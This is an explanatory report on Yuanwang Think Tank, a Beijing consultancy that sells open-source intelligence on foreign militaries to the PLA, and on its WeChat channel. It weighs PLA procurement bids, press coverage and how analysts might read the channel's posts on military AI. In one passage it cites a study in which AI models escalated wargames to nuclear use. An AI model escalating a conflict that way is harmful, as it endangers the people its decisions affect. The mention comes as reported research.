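# Yuanwang Think Tank and its WeChat account on foreign military technology and AI

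## The company behind the account and its military customers

Yuanwang Think Tank (远望智库) is a private company in Beijing that collects, translates and analyses public information about foreign armed forces and their technology. Its English brand name is Techxcope. It describes military organisations and the defence industry as its clients, and it has bid for research contracts from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). "Strategic Frontier Technology" (战略前沿技术) is a channel on the Chinese app WeChat that publishes articles on emerging and military technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). A January 2022 post on the channel has Yuanwang's email address in its header, which ties the channel to the company.

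Most people in China use WeChat, a Tencent app, to send messages and read articles. Anyone can open an "official account" there and publish to subscribers' feeds, much as writers do on Substack, according to *The WeChat AI Field Guide* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Ministries, newspapers, companies and individual enthusiasts all run such accounts. The word "official" is part of the product's name and does not indicate state backing.

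Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence drawn from information that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as budgets, manuals, trade journals or commercial satellite pictures. The US Department of Defense definition quoted in *Private Eyes* (Haver, 2023) also requires someone to collect and analyse the material systematically to meet a known or expected need.

Intelligentization (智能化) is the PLA's term for building AI and related technology into its forces and operations. The "intelligence" in this term is *zhineng*, the word that Chinese also uses in "artificial intelligence", while the "intelligence" in OSINT is *qingbao*, the kind that spies and analysts gather. Yuanwang sells *qingbao*, some of it about AI. The PLA's programme is unfinished. *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examines the technical obstacles to it that Chinese writers see, and *The People’s Liberation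 Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) singles out integration as the key to its goals. The PLA therefore has an obvious reason to read about other militaries' progress.

### Name, aims and services

The company's legal name is 北京远望智库科技咨询有限公司, or Beijing Yuanwang Think Tank Science and Technology Consulting Co., Ltd. Zoe Haver, an analyst at the American security firm Recorded Future, calls it privately owned, citing documents that her firm has not made public. She does not name its shareholders or founder, or say when it was founded, although she gives founding dates for the other four companies in her study, ranging from about 2009 to July 2017. The earliest dated evidence of Yuanwang in her notes is a 2017 article in the Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review*, in which Pan Letian, one of the researchers she links to the company, discussed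 the US Army's concept of "multi-domain battle", so Yuanwang was probably in business by then.

On its website the company presents itself as a combination of intelligence, consulting and assessment, working on national security strategy, military strategy and innovation strategy. It professes a particular interest in "frontier technology" and a patriotic purpose, part of which is "strengthening the military through science and technology". It lists seven research units:

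- a centre for future war and military requirements
- a high-level defence research institute
- a centre for the development of weapons and equipment
- a future forecasting centre
- a technology early warning centre
- a net assessment centre
- a cyberspace research centre

Net assessment is an American term for the long-range comparison of rival militaries' strengths and weaknesses, and the Pentagon gave the name to one of its offices. Technology early warning presumably means spotting a foreign advance before it becomes a weapon. Haver reports no staff numbers, so it is hard to know whether a "centre" is a full department or just a couple of people listed under a heading on a web page.

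Yuanwang offers to find, translate and summarise foreign sources, track trends in a field, and write briefs and full research reports. Haver found written products on electromagnetic spectrum warfare, drone swarms, hypersonic weapons, sixth-generation fighters, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, as well as one titled "Artificial Intelligence and National Security". Another has the same title as the US Department of Defense's roadmap for unmanned systems, so it is likely a translation or digest of that document. The company also runs Military Resources Net (军事资源网), which appears to be a directory of foreign militaries, arms makers, defence news outlets and research institutes, with a short description and public website address for each.

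This work requires people who read English and know which Pentagon office publishes what, but it doesn't require secret access. The PLA has been buying this sort of labour.

### What the PLA was buying

Most of what outsiders know about Yuanwang's military business comes from *Private Eyes*, a report by Haver that Recorded Future published in June 2023. Haver gathered procurement records that the PLA and Chinese defence companies had issued between January 2019 and January 2023, and identified 50 projects that very likely involved OSINT. She also used academic papers by military authors, articles in PLA newspapers, and the websites of the companies she profiled. She presents the 50 projects as a sample, so they can't be used to calculate any company's market share.

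The buyers came from nearly every part of the armed forces: the army, navy and air force, the Joint Staff Department, the Strategic Support Force (then the PLA's arm for space, cyber and electronic warfare), and military research academies. Their interests ranged from American and German tanks to the geostrategy of the Quad countries (the US, Japan, India and Australia). In a 2019 paper that Haver cites, researchers at the University of International Relations in Beijing proposed outsourcing and "market procurement" wherever the state's own OSINT technology fell short, with the government and intelligence agencies still in charge to protect secrets.

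In a September 2020 tender (a public notice inviting companies to bid), a body under the Academy of Military Science, a PLA research institution, complained that traditional intelligence work meant browsing foreign websites by hand, pasting and downloading what was useful, and translating it manually. It wanted web crawlers, machine translation and automatic text analysis instead. Much of what Yuanwang lists as its services is the same manual work, done by a contractor. If the PLA automates this work, demand for the company's more basic services could shrink, though no evidence shows that this has happened.

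Haver names five kinds of project that Yuanwang bid on. The navy ran one of them in two successive years, so the five account for six of her 50 entries. Each date below comes from the latest document she saw for that project, which may be the tender itself or a later notice.

| Latest document | Buyer | Subject of the work |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Army, Unit 32179 | Collection of intelligence data on foreign militaries; no further detail |
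| June 2020 | Navy, Unit 91054, likely tied to the Naval Research Academy | Strategy, equipment, logistics, doctrine, exercises and training of the world's main navies and coast guards; defence companies; the development of AI, new technologies and new materials inside China |
| September 2020 | Army, unnamed entity | Armoured vehicles of the US, India and Taiwan: simulation models, data and methods for judging their effectiveness in combat |
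| April 2021 | Navy, Unit 91054 | Very similar to the project of June 2020 |
| June 2022 | Army, unnamed entity | Regular science and technology information, split into subcontracts on subjects such as new combat concepts, intelligent unmanned technology, big data and advanced computing, and new materials |
| December 2022 | PLA, unnamed entity | Technical information on how key materials in a redacted type of foreign equipment are assessed; no further detail |

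AI and unmanned systems appear in the navy's project and the army's June 2022 project, but neither links them closely to Yuanwang. The navy asked about AI development in China, alongside a much larger request about foreign fleets. The army divided its project into subcontracts, and Haver does not record which ones Yuanwang sought, so it may have been interested in intelligent unmanned technology or in new materials. She inferred that the army's project concerned foreign countries because OSINT companies and translators of foreign military texts took part in the bidding. Her description of the armoured vehicle project mentions computer simulation but not AI.

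Other buyers in the sample wanted information specifically on AI and robotics. In January 2023 the Academy of Military Science sought a knowledge base on how the major countries use "intelligentized" equipment, and in September 2019 an army unit sought research on foreign unmanned combat equipment on land, in the air and on water. Haver lists Lanhai Changqing, a Beijing competitor, among the bidders for the unmanned equipment project. She doesn't list Yuanwang as a bidder for either project, but she gives only examples of its bids, and it may have bid on others. Judging by these records, Yuanwang follows military technology in general, and AI is one part of that.

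### A bid is not a contract

Haver introduces Yuanwang as a provider of OSINT research services to the PLA. However, her evidence for its dealings with particular PLA units consists of bids, and she reports no case in which Yuanwang won. She does report bidding results where she has them. For example, DataExa, an AI company in Xiamen, came first in the bidding for a project on foreign ground forces in November 2022. The inference that Yuanwang supplied the PLA rests on its own claim to advise military organisations and on the fact that it kept bidding for some three years. A company that bids for that long has probably won something, but this is a guess about how businesses behave, and no published contract confirms it.

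Outsiders cannot easily check the bids, because Haver's notes on the procurement records refer to source documents held by Recorded Future. She does give the projects' Chinese titles, which readers could search for. Her description of Yuanwang's centres and services is easier to check because she links to archived copies of the company's web pages, though these are the company's own description of itself.

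Recorded Future, which published *Private Eyes*, sells threat intelligence to more than 1,600 businesses and government organisations. *Private Eyes* ends by advising governments and companies to consider limiting Chinese collection of their public data, and Recorded Future gains when readers take that threat seriously. This interest matters little for a list of research centres or a project title. It matters more for the general conclusions, which rely heavily on judgements of "almost certainly" and "very likely", and especially for the claim that OSINT gives the PLA an advantage over Western militaries. All six entries on Yuanwang could be accurate and still give that claim little support.

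### Knowfar, the better-documented rival

Knowfar (诺方知远), founded around 2009, competed with Yuanwang for the army's 2019 data collection project and for both rounds of the navy's project. PLA buyers have also chosen Knowfar by name, and there is no public record of them doing the same for Yuanwang.

In May 2019 Unit 61716 announced that it was seeking Knowfar's database of translated material on foreign militaries, to install on its internal network, through single-source procurement, which doesn't invite competitors. It justified the lack of competition by citing the authority of Knowfar's research institute and Knowfar's exclusive, copyrighted products. Haver says the unit is very likely 311 Base, a psychological warfare organisation that reportedly targets Taiwan. In March 2021 another PLA unit, which Haver could not identify, also selected a Knowfar database through single-source procurement.

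This is much better evidence of a working relationship than a string of bids. It is harder to judge whether it also means that the PLA thinks more highly of Knowfar. Knowfar's main offering is a database that it built and owns, so anyone who wants that database has to buy it from Knowfar. Several companies offer translation, summaries and trend tracking, so a buyer has good reason to invite competing bids. Yuanwang could be well regarded and still have to compete for each contract.

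### What "think tank" means here

Yuanwang is a consulting company with the words "think tank" in its registered name. Lanhai Changqing used to have them in its name too, and still calls itself a think tank while it bids for PLA work. In English, the term usually suggests an institute that lives on grants or donations and publishes to influence policy. For companies like these, it is mostly a brand. They use it to show clients that they sell analysis, and journalists can use it as a respectable way to introduce the companies' staff.

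The PLA unit that bought Knowfar's database in 2021 used the term more narrowly. It said Knowfar's institute was the only "social think tank" in China (apparently meaning one outside the state) to have received a "defense think tank qualification". If that was right, Yuanwang did not hold the qualification in March 2021. But the unit was explaining why it had bought the database without a competition, so it had a motive to make Knowfar sound unique. Haver reports the statement as the unit's claim.

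Yuanwang's brand has helped it get press coverage. In 2018 and 2019 its experts commented on Russia's military internet, American missile defence and China's purchase of the Russian S-400 air defence system. The three articles Haver cites for this all appeared on China Military Net, the PLA's news site, and were by the same reporter, Zhang Qiang, so a single contact may account for them. In November 2020 *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the armed forces, used Yuanwang's figures on the arms imports and exports of the US, Russia, France, Japan, Australia and other countries in an article about the world's hundred largest arms companies. People from Yuanwang have also written for official outlets. Li Daguang published an article on the PLA's "steady and peaceful" development in the state newspaper *China Daily* in August 2022, and Lan Shunzheng wrote about European air defence for China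 Military Online that October. Hong Kong's English-language press has also quoted Yuanwang's researchers.

PLA editors evidently regard the company as a safe source on foreign weapons, but that does not make it an official voice. A newspaper that borrows its table of arms exports has not adopted its views. It is also unclear how closely the writers are tied to the company. In March 2020, the website of Lanhai Changqing, a rival, carried an article under Lan Shunzheng's name about Russia's planned force of combat robots. The rival may have reprinted the piece, or Lan may have written for whoever asked, as some commentators elsewhere do.

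It is uncertain how much of this is still true in 2026. The last dated trace of Yuanwang in Haver's study is the December 2022 project, and her records stop a month later, so they can't show whether the company stayed active after that. No evidence found from 2025 or 2026 shows the company bidding, trading or closing down.

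## What the account publishes and how it presents foreign military AI

An article on the account may be a translation of a foreign text, a reprint from another Chinese publication, or an analysis by Yuanwang's own people, and whose view it expresses depends on which of these it is. A translated Pentagon strategy gives the Pentagon's view of AI, and a reprinted paper gives the view of the academics who wrote it. Yuanwang's own view can appear only in articles signed by its people or in an introduction or comment added by the account. The choice of what to publish is weaker evidence of that view, since an editor can pick a text because it is useful, popular or free.

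Very little of the account's output can be read outside WeChat. A small number of searches found one complete post, a reprint about Chinese industry dated 5 January 2022. They found no posts on American or other foreign military AI from any year, including 2025 and 2026. Such posts may well exist, because search engines outside the app index few WeChat articles, and a company that sells a product called "Artificial Intelligence and National Security" has an obvious reason to write about the subject. But without a post to compare with its original, it is impossible to tell what the account keeps, cuts or adds when it covers a Pentagon strategy or a DARPA programme.

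### The post of 5 January 2022

The post survives as a copy on China Pharmaceutical University's website. It reprints *面向2035年的战略新兴产业发展趋势* (roughly, "Trends in strategic emerging industries towards 2035"), a 2020 paper by Wang Hainan, Wang Liheng and colleagues from 中国工程科学, the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

The phrase 远望智库预见未来, "Yuanwang Think Tank foresees the future", appears directly under the title, where WeChat normally displays an author's name. (*Yuanwang* itself means to gaze into the distance.) Next come the account's name and the time of posting, 11.49 at night, followed by a Beijing landline number, a mobile number, a WeChat ID and an email address at techxcope.com. The header credits the journal and the five authors only after these details, so a reader who took the top line for a byline would credit Yuanwang with a paper that it did not write. The contact details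 also suggest that the account publishes free articles to reach people who might pay the company for research.

The credit lists the journal, the year and all the authors, which is enough to find the paper, but it has no volume, issue or page numbers and no statement that the journal gave permission.

The paper grew out of a project that the Academy began in 2018 to advise on China's 14th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2021 to 2025, and on the decade after it. Wang Hainan and colleagues cover six industries: information technology, biotechnology, high-end equipment, new materials, low-carbon industry and digital media. They want China to become a world leader in AI, cloud computing and big data within the plan period, and they forecast sales of 35 trillion yuan for the information technology industry by 2025. They worry most about dependence on foreign suppliers for basic components, materials,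 core equipment and industrial software. They propose ending this dependence through concentrated national research programmes, with AI, integrated circuits and biomedicine among the priorities.

The paper therefore treats AI as an industry to build, and the "security" it discusses is mostly security of supply. It does not discuss whether AI systems are reliable or stay under human control. It also hardly mentions the armed forces. It lists military drones beside airliners and transport aircraft as products to develop, and calls for carbon fibre that meets both military and civilian needs. A defence manufacturer could still use the paper as a guide to where state money was likely to go, which may be why an account on military technology ran it.

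The post's first paragraph repeats, almost word for word, a passage from the start of the paper's fourth part about a difficult international environment, industrial security and China's ambitions for 2035. Somebody, probably an editor at the account, copied it to the top as an introduction. The body contains only two reference numbers, 8 and 9, and the post has no reference list. Numbers 1 to 7 presumably appeared earlier in the original, so either the numbers or the sentences around them are missing. The account may have removed them, or the university may have lost them when copying the text.

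Nobody added a comment or an update to the text. It advises on how to shape the five-year plan, which was already a year old by January 2022. A reader going by the post's date would think the advice was newer than it was.

The post shows that the account publishes domestic research as well as foreign material, but one post isn't enough to establish the proportion of each. The post contains none of Yuanwang's own writing about AI. At most, Yuanwang chose the opening paragraph.

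### Foreign sources and how to credit them

In 2019, researchers at the PLA's Army Service Academy published a table of foreign sources worth collecting, which Haver translates. It includes the White House, American national strategy documents, military and security bills in the US Congress, Pentagon budget information, US military standards, NATO publications, American war colleges, the commercial publisher Janes, and think tanks such as the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Yuanwang's catalogue, which includes a Pentagon roadmap and a title on DARPA, fits that list. The WeChat account may use the same kinds of sources, but this is only a reasonable guess.

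Taiwan's defence ministry publishes translations of similar material, and these are easy to trace to their sources. Its monthly digest of foreign military writing, 國防譯粹, was still being published in April 2025, when the issue opened with *美陸軍可調整構型虛擬集體訓練儀之發展*, on a virtual trainer for the US Army. *改變戰局的人工智慧* (Allen and Husain 2019), in the July 2019 issue, is a translation of "AI Will Change the Balance of Power" by John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, who founded an AI company. The first page lists the authors, the American magazine and month of the original (*Proceedings*, August 2018), the translator and the reviewer. The authors' biographies, their notes and a line recording the magazine's permission appear at the end. *下一代情報整合* (Gorman 2020), a translated *Marine Corps Gazette* article on AI and intelligence work, has the same four credits.

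A separate Taiwanese army journal gives a good example of how to disclose a cut. Its October 2024 issue carries part of a US Army War College study by Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues (2024) under the title *信賴AI* ("Trusting AI"). The editors name the translator, link to the original and explain that they had room only for the summary. The account's January 2022 post is also incomplete but has no such notice.

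A translation with full credits is not necessarily neutral. For example, the Taiwanese translator of Allen and Husain calls China 中共 ("Chinese Communists"), where an American magazine would normally print "China". But a reader who knows the issue of *Proceedings* can look up the original and see the change.

The same article also shows why a translated opinion should be attributed to its author. Allen and Husain warn that political and military leaders may find some wars easier to justify when the losses are machines instead of people, and they doubt that the results can always be controlled. Taiwan's ministry gave its officers that warning to read, but this does not mean the ministry agrees with it. Likewise, if the account translated an American article on the dangers of autonomous weapons, that would not mean Yuanwang agreed with the argument.

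The PLA can also read such articles untranslated. In March 2021, according to Haver, a Chinese navy buyer was seeking original-language editions of *Proceedings* and the *Marine Corps Gazette*. So even a complete archive of the account would show only part of what the Chinese armed forces read about American AI.

### What Yuanwang's people have signed

Haver links two signed articles on American military innovation to Yuanwang's researchers. Both appeared in 科技导报 (*Science & Technology Review*), a journal of the China Association for Science and Technology. The articles are old enough to be historical, and their titles alone are not enough to establish what either author argued.

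Pan Letian's 2017 article is titled 美军"多域战"的实质及启示. Haver translates this as "The Ins and Outs of US Military 'Multi-Domain Battle'", but a more literal version would be "The substance of the US military's 'multi-domain battle' and its lessons". The last word, 启示, means something closer to "lessons" or "implications", and Chinese writing on foreign armed forces often uses it to introduce what China's own side should learn. The title therefore suggests some interest in the US as an example, though the lesson could as easily be how to defeat the concept as how to copy it.

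Multi-domain battle was the US Army's idea of combining operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. It later grew into "multi-domain" and then "joint all-domain" operations. *Chinese Views of All Domain Operations* (2020), a study from the US Air Force's Air University, explains that Chinese officers are more likely to try to counter the concept if they think it is feasible, and may prepare the wrong response if they misunderstand it. A bad translation by a company that explains American concepts to military clients could therefore do real harm. However, the study relies on sources the PLA produced, so its findings can't be taken as Pan's opinion.

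The title of Huang Zhicheng's 2018 article, "The Success and the Challenge of DARPA's Technological Innovation", suggests some admiration and some reservations. Yuanwang was not alone in writing about DARPA. In the same issue of the journal, Li, Cheng and colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Science published *Analysis of the deployment of biotechnology projects* (2018). They found that DARPA's biotechnology office had grown from 23 projects at its founding in 2014 to 31, and they identified brain-computer interfaces and rapid disease diagnosis among its priorities. The lead author's listed speciality is biotechnology *qingbao*, the same kind of intelligence that Yuanwang sells.

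Neither title mentions AI. The signed piece that comes closest is Lan Shunzheng and Li Wei's article on Russian combat robots. According to its title, Russia was preparing to complete the robot force before 2025. The title does not specify whether the robots are controlled by AI or remotely by soldiers.

The texts found don't show whether Yuanwang treats American military AI as a threat, an example to follow, or both. Pan's title suggests an example to follow, Huang's suggests one with faults, and the company's patriotic statement of purpose is consistent with either view. None of the texts found under the name of anyone at Yuanwang makes recommendations for China on military AI or discusses the safety, reliability or control of such systems. There are so few texts that these omissions are almost no evidence of Yuanwang's views.

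Other Chinese authors have published assessments of American military AI. *美军人工智能技术发展态势* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024), from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, examines the US military's AI strategy, project spending and academic output. It concludes that the US military has a comprehensive strategy, sustained high investment and a relative lead in the best and most original research. The abstract presents the US as the front-runner, but offers no advice for China and does not mention safety.

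Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, are much more openly worried. The two academics, from two Shanghai universities, argue that the US is letting AI spread from conventional into nuclear weapons. They say this increases the temptation to strike first in a crisis, makes escalation more likely and could start an arms race in which each side knows less about the other's forces. They want China to build up its own intelligentized forces, promote international rules for military AI and look for areas of cooperation with Washington. Chinese authors can evidently discuss the control of military AI in print, at least when they are writing about American weapons. A consulting company whose clients want to know about foreign weapons may have less reason to raise the subject than academics who study strategic stability.

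## How analysts outside China use the account

Searches under the Chinese names of the account and the company, and under "Techxcope", "Yuanwang" and "Yuan Wang", found no foreign study, translation or source list that cites a post from the account. The searches were limited and a footnote to a WeChat article is easy to miss, so such citations may exist. The searches did find foreign use of the company in one research report and a few press stories from 2022 and 2023, but none relies on Yuanwang for a claim about AI.

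### Research and press

Haver's June 2023 research report, *Private Eyes*, treats Yuanwang as one of its subjects rather than as an authority on Chinese military AI. None of its notes on the company cites a WeChat post.

Newspapers outside mainland China have asked Yuanwang to comment on China's own weapons, although the company's business is foreign ones. Kristin Huang quoted Zhou Chenming, "a researcher at the Techxcope think tank in Beijing", in *Chinese military’s potential in the South China Sea boosted by Hainan amphibious assault ship* (South China Morning Post, 8 May 2022). Zhou claimed that the *Hainan*, which had joined the Chinese navy a year earlier, strengthened deterrence and could supply the South China Sea islands more efficiently because one ship carries helicopters, hovercraft and amphibious assault vehicles.

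Eight weeks later the same newspaper quoted Zhou again, as a researcher at the "Yuan Wang military science and technology institute". Given the name and the researcher, this is almost certainly Yuanwang. Zhou saw a Chinese missile interceptor test as a sign that Beijing was willing to invest more in technology like the American Ground-based Midcourse Defence system. IDSA's *China Sylloge* (2022), a digest from an Indian defence institute, reproduces Minnie Chan's story from the 2 July issue. Haver doesn't list the story, and a search for "Techxcope" alone would miss it.

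Yuanwang got its widest foreign coverage from an online meeting it organised on 9 September 2022. Peng Xianjue, a senior nuclear weapons scientist and former top adviser to the weapons programme, announced there that the government had approved a huge pulsed-power plant in Chengdu, and predicted fusion energy by 2028. Stephen Chen's *China's top weapons scientist says nuclear fusion power is 6 years away* reported the speech in the South China Morning Post on 14 September. The Independent's *Nuclear fusion power is just 6 years away* and a story in the EurAsian Times, an Indian outlet, later repeated Chen's phrase "Beijing-based think tank". The Independent credited the Hong Kong paper, so its wording does not independently confirm what Yuanwang is. A company that can get Peng to speak has some standing in Chinese defence circles, and the meeting is better evidence of that than Zhou's quotations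 are.

Neither story that quotes Zhou introduces him as independent, but "think tank" and "institute" both sound impartial, and neither introduction mentions the company's military business. That information would have been useful to readers, because Yuanwang had bid twice for research contracts from the Chinese navy by May 2022, when Zhou was praising one of the navy's ships. Huang is unlikely to have known about the bids, which Haver published a year later, but the company says openly on its website that it wants military clients. No quotation of a Yuanwang researcher in the foreign press after July 2022 was found.

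### Databases, reading lists and specialist studies

Scout, a database from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), summarises Chinese writing on science and technology in English. According to ETO's *Documentation*, it draws on private technology sites and think tanks, so the account would fit. *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), the editors' picks for May to July 2026, contains 29 items, none from the account or Yuanwang. Fourteen come from EEFocus, an electronics trade site, and only one, on an exhibition of AI and unmanned systems in Beijing, is about Chinese military technology. The picks are a small part of the database, so the account could be elsewhere in it.

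*China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) collects readings on Chinese AI and policy, chiefly for people who don't read Chinese easily. Its sections on China's domestic AI policy and on competition with the West don't include the account. Given the list's audience, the omission is weak evidence about the account's quality.

Specialists in Chinese military AI have mostly based their studies on sources other than Yuanwang's account. Bresnick used 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), writing for the American research institute RAND, used more than 100 articles from 16 journals with PLA ties, along with statements by officers. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, used thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Any of these studies could still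 cite Yuanwang in a footnote.

### Three readings of one post

Suppose the account published an article on the Pentagon's roadmap for unmanned systems, a title already in Yuanwang's catalogue. This hypothetical article states that drones must decide more for themselves because an enemy will jam their links to human operators. An analyst abroad could read that statement as the Pentagon's opinion translated into Chinese, as Yuanwang's own opinion, or as a sign of what the PLA thinks.

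The analyst should first find the American document and compare it with the post. If a sentence in the post is also in the original, the opinion is the Pentagon's, and the post shows only that Chinese readers could get this American argument in their own language on that date. The comparison may also reveal cuts. If the roadmap required a person to approve each strike and the Chinese version left this out, a foreign reader might suspect that somebody disliked the requirement. One cut is weak evidence because editors also cut for length, though length would be a poor explanation for the same kind of cut in ten posts.

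If the sentence isn't in the original, the next step is to find out who added it. A signed comment or introduction would suggest that the company did. An unsigned addition is harder to attribute, because the account may have reprinted the article from another Chinese publication with the addition already in it. Searching for the sentence in Chinese may show where it came from, but the line under the title won't, as the January 2022 post shows. It also helps to read the author's other work. Someone who has argued for more autonomous drones in several signed articles probably believes in them, whereas a single sentence might have been written to please a client.

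To go from the account to conclusions about the PLA, an analyst needs a text from the PLA. Zhang (2024), *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, is a good example because its author, audience and political purpose are all on record. It appeared in *People's Navy*, in a series meant to help naval personnel understand intelligent warfare and Xi Jinping's call for faster development of unmanned combat forces, and the US Naval War College translated it. Another example is *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, an English version of an article on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The article is by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University. Hu was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

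A PLA text that agrees with the post would still not prove that one influenced the other, because the PLA author may have read the same Pentagon roadmap. The post cannot have been a source if the PLA text is older, but it clearly was an influence if the PLA author cites it. A PLA request for proposals for drones that keep working when their links fail would be stronger evidence of what the PLA wants than either text, because it would show the PLA looking for someone to build them.

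Even so, a claim about what "the PLA thinks" would usually be too broad. *PLA Watch #1* (Morris and Gao, 2025), a newsletter from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, compared two Chinese military views of AI and deterrence. A *PLA Daily* article questioned whether AGI could be the "ultimate deterrent", arguing that deterrence relies on human judgement and that a fast, rigid machine leaves less room for bargaining. Other researchers with PLA ties were more hopeful. They thought AI could help each side read the other's signals, though they too saw a risk that it would favour striking first. An analyst who had found only one of these articles could easily have reported its view as the Chinese position. Haver gives the same caution about her own Chinese sources, which she thinks probably show how people inside these institutions think but don't necessarily represent official policy.

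### Whether such sources are worth using

The best reason to read the account is that it shows what is available to Chinese readers interested in defence. A dated translation can help an analyst judge whether an American idea has reached a wider Chinese audience, whatever the translator's motives. But citing a post doesn't show how many people read it. No readership figures for the account were found, and it is unknown how many of its subscribers are officers, engineers, students or hobbyists.

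The account's defenders can also point out that China has published no strategy devoted to military AI, and that its 2015 and 2019 defence white papers touch on the subject only briefly. Bresnick adds that foreign assessments often leave out what the Chinese themselves say about their progress. This is a fair reason to read more Chinese sources, but a weaker reason to read this account. Bresnick filled the gap with articles in which Chinese defence experts discuss China's own difficulties, which a translation about American drones doesn't cover. The studies from Georgetown and RAND also show that a patient researcher can find plenty of PLA material, so the account is rarely the only source available.

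The most obvious objection is that Yuanwang gains commercially if foreign technology looks urgent, which is a reason to discount alarming headlines and excited introductions. This motive matters less for the body of a translation, which anyone can check against the original. It also makes the choice of articles a rough clue to what Yuanwang expects its customers to want, though popular articles may serve only to attract subscribers.

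Critics can also object that outsiders don't know how much authority Yuanwang has. This matters a great deal when an analyst draws conclusions about Chinese plans or capabilities, but not when the question is whether a Pentagon document was available in Chinese in a given month, since the date of the post settles that. In *Overtaking on the Curve?*, a 2023 study of Chinese defence AI, Lee reports that most Chinese and many foreign analysts think the PLA is still far from revolutionary uses of the technology, so a post about what AI weapons could do is a poor guide to what China has.

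The most serious objection for foreign analysts is that they may mistake their own side's ideas for Chinese ones. A Chinese company could translate an American officer's article, and a Western author could then cite the translation as Chinese doctrine. No such case involving the account turned up, but Chinese military writing contains plenty of foreign material that could be misattributed in the same way. The *PLA Daily* authors who doubted AGI's value as a deterrent cited a Cornell University study in which AI models escalated wargames to nuclear use, and their more hopeful colleagues drew on Western deterrence scholars such as Alex Wilner and Heather Williams.

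However, a borrowed idea can be sincerely held. Haver describes a 2022 paper in which a lecturer at the National Defense University repeatedly cited American and NATO handbooks to argue that China needed similar standards for open-source intelligence. Tracing a sentence to an American original therefore shows who thought of it first, but not whether anyone in China has adopted it. The account by itself is good evidence that ideas are circulating but poor evidence that they have been adopted, which is what most foreign readers interested in Chinese military AI want to know.

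### The 2025 rules and access from abroad

China's "Administrative Measures for the Dissemination of Military Information on the Internet" took effect on 1 March 2025. Morris and Gao discussed the rules in the January 2025 issue of *PLA Watch*, though the state secrets administration did not announce them until 9 February. Ten Communist Party agencies endorsed them.

The PLA had worried about such leaks for years. In 2020, according to Haver, an official at its news centre warned that foreign intelligence agencies were piecing together "military secrets" from public media. The official listed mistakes that helped them, such as publishing unprocessed pictures of equipment sites or speculating about the performance of precision weapons. Morris and Gao also found two *PLA Daily* articles on the subject, which they call rare. In one, the author wanted a legal framework and complained of unregulated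 accounts that sensationalise military affairs, leak sensitive information or mislead readers. The other was partly about influencers and viral posts.

Morris and Gao expected the rules to reduce the images, maps and news of troop movements that Chinese internet users and military bloggers shared. They thought foreign PLA watchers would miss this material because official sources had already shrunk. In December 2024, for example, people filmed what many believed to be a new stealth fighter over two Chinese cities. The defence ministry did not acknowledge the flight, and images shared online were among the few sources of information about it. Morris and Gao could not tell how the rules would affect foreign reporting.

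No report that the rules affected the account turned up, and neither did any post from after January 2022, so posts from before and after the rules can't be compared. Morris and Gao describe the rules as covering information on China's own forces, and a translated Pentagon strategy contains little of that. The complaint about sensational accounts is vaguer and could make any military channel on WeChat more careful. Yuanwang's researchers probably take a bigger risk when they discuss Chinese ships and interceptors with a Hong Kong newspaper, but the last such quotation found is from July 2022, so the rules can't explain why the quotations stopped.

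Some official sources stayed open. Exovera's *PLA Service Articles Published in May 2025* (2025), an English digest, still drew on the websites of the defence ministry and China Military Network two months after the rules took effect. Asia Society Center for China Analysis' *PLA Watch #5* (2025) also used Chinese primary sources that month. The state controls much of this material and had already decided what to leave out. For example, Exovera observes that PLA articles generally don't give units' true designations. The continued availability of this material is therefore weak evidence of what happened to private channels.

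Individual pages also disappear, and it is often impossible to establish why. The person who posted the translation of Rong and Hu's article noted that a link to the complete *PLA Daily* issue had stopped working. The account's January 2022 post is known only from a copy. Anyone abroad who wants to cite a post is safer saving it, with its header and date, on the day they find it.
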